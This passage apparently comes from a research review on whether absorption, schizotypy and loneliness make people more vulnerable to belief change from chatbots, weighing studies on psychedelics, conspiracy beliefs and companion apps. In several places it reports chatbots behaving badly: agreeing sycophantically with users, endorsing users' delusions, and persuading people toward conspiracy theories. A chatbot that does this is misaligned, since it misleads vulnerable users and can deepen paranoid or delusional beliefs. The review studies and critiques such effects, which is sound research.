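Absorption is more closely connected with unusual experience than with hypnosis. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann has spent years studying why some believers hear God speak or feel him beside them, while others in the same church pray just as sincerely and don't. Luhrmann and Weisman (2022) argue that such experiences come more easily to people who are high in absorption, who pray or meditate, and who think of the mind as "porous", so that thoughts or spirits can pass between it and the outside world. In their team's four studies of more than 2,000 people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, absorption and porosity each separately helped predict who reported vivid experiences of gods and spirits.

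*Trait absorption relates to experiences of spirit communication* (2026) found moderate to strong correlations between absorption and reported contact with spirits among 342 practitioners of Afro-Caribbean traditions such as Candomblé and Vodun. The link was stronger for the parts of the absorption scale about imagination and altered states than for the part about responding to sights and sounds. Some of the correlation is close to circular, because the scale asks whether people sometimes feel the presence of someone who isn't there. Participants also answered only once, so years of contact with spirits could have raised their absorption scores. These experiences aren't delusions, because the practitioners' culture explains them.

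Zhou, de Wied and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of hallucinogen persisting perception disorder and thought disturbance symptoms*, come closer to testing whether absorption predicts a change in belief. They surveyed 654 people a week before a planned psychedelic experience and again two and four weeks after it, though only 212 responded at four weeks. At that point, 28 per cent scored higher than in the first survey on magical ideation, which includes beliefs such as that thoughts can influence distant events. Each extra point on the absorption scale was associated with about 6 per cent higher odds of such an increase, so a person scoring 10 points higher would have about 1.8 times the odds.

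The results were different for delusional ideation, a milder form of the thinking seen in delusions. Scores fell on average, and neither absorption nor anything else the researchers measured predicted which people would be among the 24 per cent whose scores rose. This might mean that absorption makes people more open to magical ideas without making them more prone to delusions. But only about 50 people's scores rose, so the study could have missed a real predictor.

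The result for magical ideation isn't secure either. The study had no comparison group that took no drug, and the analysis didn't include people's starting scores. Someone who rejects nearly every magical statement will probably score close to zero both times, while someone with a middling score can move up or down by chance. If people high in absorption more often have middling scores, more of them will go up even if the drug has no effect. More will go down too, but the analysis counted only increases. The published table also gives an odds ratio of 1.01 for absorption, although the coefficient in the same row implies about 1.06, and several other rows have similar mismatches.

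The results of small studies of absorption can depend on one participant. Timmermann, Roseman and colleagues (2018), in *DMT Models the Near-Death Experience*, gave the psychedelic drug DMT to 13 volunteers. Absorption correlated at 0.57 with how closely the experience resembled a near-death experience, but the correlation wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. When the researchers left out one outlier, it fell to 0.45, and the corresponding correlation for delusional ideation fell from 0.61 to 0.19.

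In Daniel and Mason's drug-free experiment, participants sat alone for 25 minutes in a room with no light and almost no sound, then filled in a questionnaire about psychosis-like experiences during that time. They later answered it again about how they felt in normal conditions.

| Group | Normal conditions | In the dark room | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to hallucinations | 43.0 | 53.9 | 10.9 |
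| Not prone | 17.6 | 29.6 | 12.0 |

These averages don't support Daniel and Mason's conclusion that hallucination proneness was the best predictor of the increase in unusual experiences. The prone group reported far more of them in both conditions, but the room added about the same amount to each group's score, as the chatbot did in the first version of the worked example about dreams. Distorted perceptions may be an exception. They rose by 8.5 points in the prone group and 5.9 in the other, a difference Daniel and Mason report as significant.

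Neither yielding to leading questions nor fantasy proneness helped predict scores in the dark room once the researchers had controlled for group and anxiety. They see this as evidence that people really had the experiences and weren't just agreeing with odd questions. That seems reasonable for leading questions, but the study was a weak test of fantasy proneness. The hallucination-prone group averaged 14 out of 25 on the fantasy proneness questionnaire and the other group averaged 5, so with 46 people it was almost impossible to separate the two traits. In an earlier study that they discuss, however, Harald Merckelbach and Vincent van de Ven had students listen to white noise, and fantasy proneness was a better predictor than hallucination proneness of who reported hearing the song "White Christmas", which wasn't playing.

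### Would absorption matter in a long conversation with a chatbot?

No published study seems to have given a scale of hypnotic suggestibility, absorption or fantasy proneness to chatbot users and measured how far their beliefs changed. The case for absorption as a vulnerability therefore rests on an argument, which goes something like this:

1. People high in absorption become more engrossed in conversations with a chatbot.
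2. While they are engrossed, they are less likely to question what it writes.
3. They are also more likely to have striking experiences, such as a feeling that someone is really there.
4. They take those experiences as evidence, and their beliefs change.

People high in absorption should, almost by definition, become more engrossed in chatbots, but the setting probably matters. The absorption scale asks about things like music, nature and imagination, and a person who is engrossed by a symphony might still be bored by a chatbot that helps with their tax return. A months-long role-play with an AI companion seems much more likely to absorb them. Nobody has tested this with the scale.

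It is harder to say whether engrossed people question less. The best evidence comes from a 2000 study of fiction, in which Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found that readers who felt more "transported" into a story noticed fewer false notes in it and held beliefs closer to those the story implied. But someone completely focused on a conversation may also follow it more closely and spot a contradiction that a distracted person would miss. In McGuire's terms, absorption could raise both the chance of taking a message in and the chance of yielding to it, which would make absorbed people easier to persuade. If it raised only the first, good arguments might help them more and bad ones might harm them more. Again, nobody has tested this with chatbots.

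The research on religion partly supports the claim about striking experiences, but many of the believers in those studies had practised prayer for years, in communities that taught them what to notice. *From chatbots to astral intelligences* argues that chatbots can encourage something similar by strengthening a sense that the mind and the world are not fully separate, for instance when a reply seems to read the user's mind. Its evidence comes from posts on sites such as Reddit and TikTok and a discussion with one person in the United Kingdom. This evidence shows that some people talk about AI in spiritual terms, but it can't show that they are high in absorption or that chatbots made them think this way.

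A powerful experience doesn't necessarily change what a person believes. Someone who thinks a sense of presence comes from their own imagination can enjoy it and remain sure that the chatbot is a program, while someone with a porous idea of the mind might decide that a spirit is speaking through the chatbot. If that's right, a few questions about how a person thinks the mind works could predict belief change better than the absorption scale does. Zhou and colleagues' results for magical ideation fit the idea that absorbed people draw more unusual conclusions from strange experiences, but a psychedelic trip is a far stronger experience than a conversation with a chatbot.

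Suppose all four premises are true. Absorption could still be a weak predictor, because the relationship loses strength at every step. If absorption correlated at 0.4 with becoming engrossed, which correlated at 0.4 with having striking experiences, which in turn correlated at 0.4 with belief change, and there were no other route between them, absorption would correlate with belief change at

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064.

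By the usual standard, researchers would need about 1,900 chatbot users to detect a correlation that small. To show that absorption changes the effect of the conversation itself, they would need about 7,700 people, half of them in a control group. The correlations here are invented, and fairly large by the standards of personality research. The overall relationship would be stronger if absorption affected belief change directly, for example because absorbed people check claims less, or if the effect were much larger among the few people with extreme scores.

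The practical obstacles to a first study are small. People took the German test of phenomenological control on their own computers, and half finished within 16 minutes. Researchers could give that test and the absorption scale on one day, then invite people back weeks later for what looks like unrelated research. They could reuse the dream experiment from the worked example, but have the control group discuss dreams with a neutral chatbot. To test the last two premises, they would also have to ask participants whether anything felt strange during the conversation and what they thought had caused it.

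## Schizotypy and proneness to psychosis

Schizotypy is a range of traits in the general population that resemble mild features of psychosis, such as magical thinking and odd perceptions. People high in schizotypy tend to take strange experiences as signs or messages. It is the trait most obviously connected with delusions, but the evidence that it makes people vulnerable to chatbots consists mostly of one survey and a plausible theory.

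### Three dimensions, and what the scales measure

Psychologists usually divide schizotypy into three dimensions. The positive dimension covers magical beliefs, odd perceptions, suspicion and a feeling that unrelated events refer to oneself. The negative dimension covers social withdrawal and taking little pleasure in things. The disorganised dimension covers muddled thinking and odd speech. Someone can be high on one and low on the others, so a socially withdrawn person may have no unusual beliefs.

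*Urban Legends and Paranormal Beliefs* (Dagnall, Denovan and colleagues, 2017) used the brief Schizotypal Personality Questionnaire, which has separate subscales for the three dimensions. *Toward a Better Understanding of the Relationship between Belief in the Paranormal* (Dagnall, Denovan and colleagues, 2016) used a short form of the Oxford-Liverpool Inventory of Feelings and Experiences, which adds a fourth subscale for impulsive behaviour. The Magical Ideation Scale covers only part of the positive dimension.

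| Scale | Length | Examples of what people are asked (paraphrased) |
|---|---|---|
| Schizotypal Personality Questionnaire, brief version | 22 yes-or-no items | Have you sensed a person or force near you when nobody was there? (positive) Do you find it hard to get close to people? (negative) Do you use words in odd ways? (disorganised) |
| Oxford-Liverpool Inventory | 104 items, or 43 in the short form | Do you often see shapes in the dark? (positive) Have you enjoyed very few things in life? (negative) Do you get confused when a lot happens at once? (disorganised) |
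| Magical Ideation Scale | 30 true-or-false items | Objects at home sometimes seem to have moved while I was out. |

A total score can hide these differences, and not every subscale works well in every sample. In *The Relationship Between Schizotypy and Latent Inhibition and Conditioned Inhibition*, Myles, Cheke and Garrison (2026) gave the full Oxford-Liverpool Inventory to 260 adults. Unusual experiences correlated at 0.59 with disorganisation but only at 0.13 with the negative subscale. The low correlation is weak evidence that the negative dimension is a separate trait, because that subscale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.20. Its scores were mostly noise, which would keep its correlation with any other measure low.

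A high score on any of these scales is not a diagnosis. Clinicians diagnose schizotypal personality disorder when odd beliefs, eccentric behaviour and discomfort with closeness form a lasting pattern that causes significant difficulty. The label "clinical high risk" requires an interview with a clinician and applies to people, usually young, who have recently developed mild or brief psychotic symptoms. Roughly a quarter of them develop a psychotic disorder within three years. Clinical high risk is closer to a state than a trait, because most people with the label either recover or become ill. According to the diagnostic criteria that Hudon and Stip (2025) summarise in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, psychotic illness involves delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech, often with a major decline in functioning.

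### Is psychosis continuous with ordinary experience?

Researchers disagree about whether a student's half-belief in telepathy differs only in degree from a patient's delusions. Dagnall and colleagues (2017) describe three positions. In the quasi-dimensional or disease model, schizotypy is a milder form of schizophrenia. In the personality model, which comes from Hans Eysenck's work, psychosis is the upper end of a dimension that includes everyone. The fully dimensional model combines the two, treating schizotypy as healthy variation that also predisposes some people to illness.

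Surveys give the continuum view some support. Richard Linscott and Jim van Os (2013) pooled studies of the general population and found that about 7 per cent of people reported psychotic experiences such as hearing voices, far more than have a psychotic disorder. Mild experiences like these do predict illness, but they went away for around 80 per cent of the people who reported them, and about 7 per cent later developed a psychotic disorder.

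A smooth spread of scores doesn't show that all the scores have the same cause, though. Adult height also varies smoothly, yet a few very tall people are tall because of a pituitary tumour, and ordinary tall people don't have a milder form of it. Similarly, a patient and a healthy volunteer could give the same answer to a question about telepathy for unrelated reasons.

One way to test the continuum is to look for patients' habits of thought in healthy people with unusual beliefs. Coleman, Croft and Barkus (2022), in *The profile of unusual beliefs associated with metacognitive thinking and attributional styles*, note that earlier studies of this kind had mixed results. They surveyed 578 Australians, mostly students, and sorted them statistically into four groups: those low on all unusual beliefs, those high on all of them, those with mainly paranormal beliefs and those with mainly paranoid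 ones. The paranoid group and the group high on everything had more unhelpful beliefs about their own thoughts, such as that worry is dangerous or that thoughts must be controlled. The paranormal group had fewer, though still more than the group low on all unusual beliefs. A single line from "normal" to "psychotic" doesn't describe these people very well, because groups with many unusual beliefs differed in how unhelpful their beliefs about their own thoughts were.

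The dispute matters for chatbot research because experiments have to use harmless beliefs and healthy volunteers. If schizotypy and psychosis lie on a continuum, results from volunteers with high schizotypy scores can help us understand people at greater risk. Otherwise, those results might show who comes to believe in prophetic dreams but reveal little about who becomes delusional.

### Paranormal and conspiracy beliefs

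The link between schizotypy and paranormal belief comes mostly from the positive dimension. Among the 222 people in the 2017 study, the positive dimension had the strongest correlation with paranormal and similar beliefs, while the correlation was weak for the disorganised dimension and negligible for the negative one. *Variations in positive well-being* (Dagnall, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2024) also found that the positive dimension had the strongest link, in 2,362 people in the United Kingdom. Part of this link arises because the questionnaires overlap. A person who believes in telepathy will agree with statements about it on both a schizotypy scale and a paranormal belief scale, which raises both scores.

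The 2017 study also measured belief in urban legends, such as stories of stolen kidneys, which participants read as emails or articles. These legends are closer than paranormal beliefs to the false factual claims a chatbot might make. Once the researchers controlled for poor reality testing (difficulty telling one's own thoughts from outside information), the positive dimension of schizotypy was no longer significantly linked to belief in the legends, but it was still linked to paranormal belief. Schizotypy may therefore predict belief in hidden forces better than belief in unsupported stories.

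Pooled studies of conspiracy belief show a broadly similar pattern. In *The Conspiratorial Mind* (2023), Shauna Bowes, Thomas Costello and Arber Tasimi combined 170 studies and found that odd beliefs and experiences, a sense of threat and an antagonistic personality were among the strongest correlates of conspiracy belief. An earlier review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Psychological Research on Conspiracy Beliefs* (2019), also identifies paranoia and schizotypy as correlates.

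*Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* (Bruder et al., 2013) found that a general tendency to believe in conspiracies correlated moderately with paranoid thinking (0.45) and paranormal belief (0.46). At 0.45, about 65 of every 100 people above average in paranoid thinking would also be above average in conspiracy belief. All of the schizotypy subscales, not just those for the positive dimension, also correlated with conspiracy belief, but less strongly. *The Association Between Schizotypal Components and Conspiracist Beliefs Through Cognitive Mediators* (Barron, Furnham et al., 2018) describes a narrower pattern in earlier research, in which odd or magical thinking had the clearest link to conspiracy belief and ideas of reference (the feeling that events refer to oneself) had a weaker one.

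In a small meta-analysis, Roland Imhoff and Pia Lamberty (2018) found an average correlation of 0.36 between paranoia and conspiracy belief. *Why conspiracy theorists are not always paranoid* argues that the two are separate factors with different predictors. A paranoid person thinks that others are out to get them in particular, while a conspiracy theorist usually thinks that a powerful group is deceiving everybody. A chatbot's success in talking someone out of a theory about the moon landing is therefore weak evidence that it could calm a person who thinks their neighbours are watching them.

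### Jumping to conclusions

These correlations all concern beliefs people already hold. To explain why schizotypy might affect how beliefs change, psychologists have looked for reasoning habits associated with delusions. The best known is jumping to conclusions.

The usual test of jumping to conclusions is the beads task. A researcher shows someone two jars, one with 85 red beads and 15 blue, the other with 15 red and 85 blue. The researcher then hides the jars, picks one and draws beads from it one at a time. The person can see as many beads as they like before deciding which jar they are from. Researchers usually count a decision after one or two beads as jumping to conclusions.

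That cut-off is stricter than it sounds. If the first bead is red, the chance that it came from the mostly red jar is already 85 per cent. After two reds it is

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97.

Someone who stops there is quick but hardly irrational. But with jars split 60 to 40, two reds give a probability of only 0.69, so a person who decides after two beads is guessing. It takes nine reds in a row to get past 0.97.

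People with psychosis decide on less evidence than healthy people do. A meta-analysis by Robert Dudley and colleagues (2016) found a difference of about half a standard deviation. In the general population, the link between delusion-like ideas and deciding on less evidence is much weaker. Robert Ross and colleagues (2015), in *Jumping to Conclusions About the Beads Task?*, pooled raw data from 38 samples totaling 2,237 people and found a correlation of −0.10 between delusion-like ideas and the number of beads people asked for before deciding. The correlation was the same in the general-population samples alone. Many studies run the task only once per person, so noise probably hides some of the relationship. But if the task had a reliability of 0.5 and the delusion questionnaire 0.8, the true correlation would still be only about −0.16.

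General cognitive ability explains much of the difference in jumping to conclusions between people with psychosis and others. Giada Tripoli and colleagues (2021) gave the beads task and an IQ test to more than 800 people with a first episode of psychosis and almost 1,300 people without one. IQ accounted for about four-fifths of the relationship between being a patient and jumping to conclusions, and what remained was no longer statistically significant. Psychosis can lower people's test scores, however, so controlling for IQ may also remove some of the effect of the illness. Even so, jumping to conclusions doesn't seem to be a style of reasoning specific to psychosis, and in healthy people it's too weakly related to delusion-like ideas to help much in predicting who a chatbot would mislead.

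### Discounting evidence against a belief

The second mechanism is a bias against disconfirming evidence, which means holding on to a first interpretation when later facts count against it. To test it, researchers reveal a short story one clue at a time, and people rate several interpretations after each clue. Suppose the first clue is that Maya is sitting in a parked car outside a stranger's house. She might be spying on him, or she might have a music lesson. The next clue is that she has sheet music on her lap, and the last is that she rings the bell at exactly four o'clock. Most people sharply lower their rating for spying, but people with the bias lower it less.

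The task also includes absurd interpretations, such as that Maya is a parking meter. People who misunderstand the story or click carelessly tend to rate these too high as well, which helps to separate bias from confusion.

Lisa Buchy, Todd Woodward and Mario Liotti (2007) found this bias in students with high schizotypy scores. Benjamin McLean and colleagues (2017) pooled studies of patients and found it was stronger in those with current delusions than in those without, which suggests the bias is connected to delusions and not just to serious illness. Cognitive ability must also affect scores to some extent, because people have to read, remember and combine the clues. The absurd options only partly deal with this, so it's less certain how much of the bias ability explains.

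*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* reports that the psychiatrist Matcheri Keshavan and colleagues nevertheless list people with this bias among those vulnerable to chatbots. This is expert opinion based on research about delusions, not on measurements of the bias in chatbot users.

### Hard to argue with, easy to agree with

If high scorers do discount contrary evidence, the direction of the conversation matters a great deal. Suppose two people each think there's a 60 per cent chance that their dreams predict the future. A chatbot sends them messages for or against the idea. Each supporting message should multiply the odds by four, and each contrary one should divide them by four. The first person gives every message full weight. The second gives supporting messages full weight but contrary ones only half, so each contrary message divides the odds by two.

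| Person | Start | After one message against | After one message in favour | After three of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs both sides fully | 60% | 27% | 86% | 60% |
| Discounts contrary evidence | 60% | 43% | 86% | 92% |

In an experiment where the chatbot argued against the belief, the second person would seem hard to influence, because their belief would fall by 17 points instead of 33. An experiment with one supporting message would find no difference between the two people. Yet after a balanced conversation, the second person is almost certain. These numbers are invented, but they show how a debunking study could report that schizotypy protects people from AI persuasion even if it puts them at risk in everyday use.

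Most of the large AI experiments on conspiracy theories study debunking, and their main analyses of who changed most concern traits such as trust in AI and open-mindedness, not schizotypy. One result in *Just the Facts* comes fairly close. Before the conversation, Costello and colleagues asked believers whether the counterarguments they had heard in the past were weak. People who scored one standard deviation higher on this question lowered their belief by about 3.5 points less. They might discount counterarguments, or they might have heard bad ones. The statistical support is also thin. The result was significant on its own (p = 0.017), but the analysis was one of many that the researchers hadn't planned, and in a Bayesian comparison the data fitted no effect about equally well.

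Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran more relevant experiments, in which a chatbot argued either for or against conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an earlier account of that work, reports that the average change in belief was similar in both directions but the distributions differed. The chatbot moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more when it argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. Small shifts were more common when it argued for the theory, and belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned also rose. These results are a reason not to assume that a few vulnerable people account for the average increase in belief. But participants started out unsure, so the results may not apply to a person who already suspects something and hears it confirmed every day.

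A chatbot that agrees with its user can mislead even people who have no bias. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule while talking to a chatbot. In such a task, a person might guess that the sequence 2, 4, 6 follows the rule "even numbers going up", when the real rule is just "numbers going up". Seeing that 8, 10, 12 also fits makes the person more confident, but it doesn't test the guess because the sequence fits both rules. A popular chatbot's default replies had much the same effect as confirming examples like this one. People grew more confident but got no closer to the truth. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a simulated user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires but can still become nearly certain of something false.

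Schizotypy isn't necessary for a chatbot to strengthen a false belief, and the reported cases include people with no history of mental illness. It is still unclear whether the trait makes the effect larger. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány and colleagues simulated a user who suspects that coworkers left them out of lunch on purpose. Both the user's and the chatbot's messages became more paranoid over the conversation. But the researchers built the biases into the simulated user, so the result shows that the mechanism could work, not that real people high in schizotypy behave this way.

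### What Buck and Maheux found

The most direct evidence on psychosis risk and chatbot use comes from *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026). In July 2025, Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through the recruitment site Prolific. They excluded people who failed attention checks or skipped too many questions, which left 952.

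They measured risk with the brief Prodromal Questionnaire, which lists 21 experiences that can come before psychosis, such as feeling that familiar surroundings have become strange. People mark the experiences they have had and rate how distressing each one was. A total distress score of 20 or more put 267 people (28 per cent) in the elevated-risk group. A score that high is a reason for a proper assessment, but it doesn't establish that someone is at clinical high risk. The questionnaire also isn't a pure measure of schizotypy. It counts distress and asks about recent experiences, so a high score may reflect temporary difficulties as well as a lasting trait.

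People at elevated risk were about as likely to have used a chatbot as the others (about 90 per cent compared with 88 per cent), but the groups differed in how they used one. Buck and Maheux report these differences as odds ratios. For example, 53 people at elevated risk used chatbots several times a day and 188 didn't, which gives odds of 0.28. The odds in the low-risk group were 0.11, and dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.56.

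| Among people who had used a chatbot | Elevated risk (241 people) | Low risk (605 people) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used it several times a day | 22% | 10% | 2.56 |
| Had six or more conversations a day | 18% | 9% | 2.10 |
| Used it on the day of the survey | 43% | 30% | 1.70 |
| Usually spent over 30 minutes at a time | 13% | 10% | 1.32 (not significant) |
| Saw AI as a therapist | 46% | 22% | 3.08 |
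| Saw AI as a romantic partner | 7% | 3% | 2.62 |
| Saw AI as a friend | 51% | 29% | 2.52 |
| Saw AI as a companion | 47% | 33% | 1.76 |
| Saw AI as a sexual partner | 3% | 3% | 0.92 (not significant) |

The elevated-risk group was about twice as likely to see AI as a therapist, not three times as likely, as the odds ratio of 3.08 might suggest. They used AI more often, but their sessions weren't significantly longer, although the paper's abstract lists longer use among the differences. Higher distress scores correlated with every reason for using AI that the survey covered, most strongly with wanting emotional support (0.33, compared with 0.14 for learning).

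Buck and Maheux also wrote 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI. Between 13.3 and 30.7 per cent of the elevated-risk group agreed with each one. The statement they agreed with most was that AI is basically an attempt by powerful people to control the world, which 14.7 per cent of the low-risk group also accepted. A person could hold that view on political grounds, but other statements are harder to explain that way. In the elevated-risk group, 17 per cent said AI had given them "facts" about how others were working to harm them, compared with 3 per cent of the low-risk group. Similarly, 24 per cent of the elevated-risk group and 7 per cent of the low-risk group said AI had helped them understand secret messages meant only for them.

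Overall agreement with the statements correlated at 0.40 with the distress score. Some of that correlation comes from overlap between the two measures, since a person who worries that others control their thoughts will probably worry that AI does. A habit of agreeing with everything would also raise both scores. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the elevated-risk group would then have claimed AI as a sexual partner more often too, and they didn't.

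The answers also suggest that people prone to psychosis do not all trust a chatbot more. Nearly half the elevated-risk group saw AI as a therapist, but 16 per cent thought it was trying to read or manipulate their thoughts, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Trust in AI is one of the better predictors of belief change, so suspicion might protect some people from a chatbot's arguments, even as the chatbot becomes part of what they fear. People who think it has revealed that they are special may be at more risk when it agrees with them. A single score for psychosis risk does not distinguish between these two groups, and neither does a total schizotypy score.

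### Which came first?

Buck and Maheux asked all their questions on one occasion, and they say their data can't distinguish between three explanations. Unusual and distressing experiences may lead people to talk to chatbots, heavy chatbot use may cause or worsen the experiences, or something else, such as low mood, may lead to both. The third is quite plausible, because unusual experiences correlated at 0.56 with symptoms of depression in Myles and colleagues' sample, and a depressed person has good reason to look for emotional support at any hour.

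The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies suggesting that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use of AI. People who turn to a chatbot when they feel worse could still be harmed by it.

It would help to have a study that measured schizotypy or psychosis risk first and then tracked how chatbot use changed people's beliefs, but there seems to be none yet. The longitudinal work from 2026 addresses related questions. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up participants in an earlier experiment after a year to find out what predicted problematic use, not psychotic experiences. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs from people whose conversations contained delusions. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6 per cent of their messages and the people did so in 15.3 per cent of theirs. A statistical model in which influence ran both ways fitted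 the logs far better than one in which chatbots had no influence on people. This is some evidence for the second explanation, but a sample of people who already had delusional conversations can't show who was prone to them.

Other researchers have tested the chatbots instead of the users. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) sent fifteen models the same 30 messages from an imaginary user sliding towards psychosis. According to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026), Elaine Shen and colleagues gave psychotic prompts to several versions of ChatGPT and judged that all of them gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies unacceptably often. Newer models have since replaced those versions. Such tests show what replies a vulnerable person might read, but they don't measure how those replies would affect the person.

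Hudon and Stip list schizotypal traits as a possible risk factor but do not claim that they are a cause. They suggest testing whether the amount of AI use matters more for people with existing vulnerabilities. This would test *b*₃ in the earlier equation, with hours of use in place of a single conversation. Even a long study of this kind could mislead, because psychosis often develops over months or years, and early symptoms that no questionnaire picked up could cause both the heavy use and the later illness.

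A randomised experiment would avoid that problem, and it wouldn't have to encourage anyone's delusions. Researchers could recruit people who already use chatbots a lot, measure their schizotypy, and give a random half of them a version that agrees less readily. If agreement is especially harmful to high scorers, they should benefit most from the change. Detecting a 5-point difference in benefit would take about 2,500 people, with 28 per cent of them in the high group and the same assumptions as in the earlier sample-size table.

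## Loneliness and attachment to a chatbot

Schizotypy might explain why a person finds a strange idea convincing, but not why they would talk to a chatbot about it every night for months, which loneliness might explain. There is reasonable evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots for company and that some users become attached to them. Very little evidence addresses whether loneliness makes people more likely to believe what a chatbot writes, because most researchers have measured feelings and habits rather than beliefs.

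### What loneliness is

Loneliness is the painful feeling of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants. Isolation means having little contact with other people, however one feels about it. A widower who enjoys living alone in the country is isolated but not lonely, while a student in a crowded house can be lonely. Introversion is a preference for less company, so an introvert with two close friends may be content. Insecure attachment concerns how a person behaves in close relationships. Someone with attachment anxiety fears that others will leave or don't care enough, and may feel this even with a devoted partner. Someone with attachment avoidance is uncomfortable with closeness.

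Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. It has 20 statements describing feelings, such as no longer being close to anyone, and people rate how often they feel each one. Shorter versions have eight or three items.

Loneliness is partly a trait and partly a state. In *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?*, Bertlich, Bräscher and colleagues (2025) gave a three-item loneliness scale to a panel of Germans during the COVID-19 pandemic. Scores from the first and last surveys, three to seven months apart, correlated at 0.60. With that correlation, about 70 of every 100 people who were lonelier than average in the first survey would also be lonelier than average in the last. Hypnotic suggestibility was more stable than that over 25 years, although lockdowns were easing during the German study, which may have changed people's social lives unusually fast.

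### Three routes, and three outcomes

Loneliness could make people more vulnerable in several ways. Lonely people may spend more hours with a chatbot, which gives it more chances to influence them. They may be more likely to see it as a person and to trust it as they would a friend. They may also have fewer people around to tell them that an idea makes no sense.

Most studies of these routes measure attachment or dependence. Attachment is an emotional bond, which might show as sadness when a conversation ends. Dependence is a feeling of needing the chatbot. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes a questionnaire item on whether people feel that the AI is indispensable to their emotional life. A person could feel this way without holding any false beliefs. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 204 heavy users of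 ChatGPT and the companion app Replika and interviewed 30. They found people who were deeply attached to a chatbot but denied that it had real human qualities. Belief can also change without attachment, as it did in the conspiracy experiments after eight minutes of argument.

### More hours with the chatbot

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) provides the best evidence that loneliness leads to more chatbot use. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26 to 30 per cent had recently used a chatbot for social purposes, such as companionship or advice on life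 decisions. People who felt less socially connected tended to use chatbots more in this way four months later.

Heavy social use also tends to last. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were still heavier users, and they had also begun to use chatbots more for companionship. But people who didn't choose to use a companion may not form the habit as easily. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after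 the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

None of these studies measured whether the extra hours changed what people believed. Someone could spend those hours discussing their day or a television series.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, was the largest early trial of chatbot use and loneliness. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or free choice). Participants reported their loneliness, how much they socialised with people, their emotional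 dependence on the chatbot and their problematic (compulsive or harmful) use of it.

On average, people chatted for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, though one person averaged almost 28. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, so something other than ChatGPT, such as the time of year, may have caused these changes.

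People in the trial who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than others with similar starting scores. But the researchers didn't randomise how long anyone chatted, so a person whose month was going badly may have chatted more because of it.

At the same level of daily use, people in the voice conditions were less lonely and less dependent than those in the text condition, although this advantage shrank or disappeared among heavier users. But the mode affected how long people chatted (4.4 minutes a day for text and 6.2 for the engaging voice), so adjusting for time loses part of the benefit of random assignment.

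Several characteristics that people reported at the start predicted worse outcomes:

| Characteristic at the start | Outcome after four weeks | Size of coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger tendency to become attached to others | More loneliness | 0.11 |
| Avoiding one's own emotions | More loneliness | 0.07 |
| Having used companion chatbots before | More emotional dependence | 0.12 |
| Having used companion chatbots before | More problematic use | 0.04 |
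| Being older | More emotional dependence | 0.02 |
| Being a woman | Less socialising | 0.13 |

The coefficients all come from exploratory analyses, and they can't be ranked because the characteristics are measured in different units. Fang and colleagues don't list loneliness among the starting characteristics they connect with later dependence. Its clearest link was with later loneliness, since most people who started out lonely were still lonely at the end.

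The table also can't show whom the chatbot affected most, because without an AI-free group the trial estimates *b*₂ in the earlier equation, not *b*₃. Measurement noise could produce the same pattern even if nobody changed. A single loneliness score measures how lonely someone usually is slightly inaccurately, and an attachment questionnaire captures some of what that score misses, so attachment would help predict the final loneliness score even after the researchers adjusted for the first one.

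Among heavier users, those who discussed non-personal topics were more dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics. This may be the result most relevant to belief. Fang and colleagues wonder whether some people come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving rather than comfort. If so, these people might be more exposed to false claims than those who mainly want comfort, but the trial couldn't test this because it didn't measure beliefs.

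### Seeing a person in the chatbot

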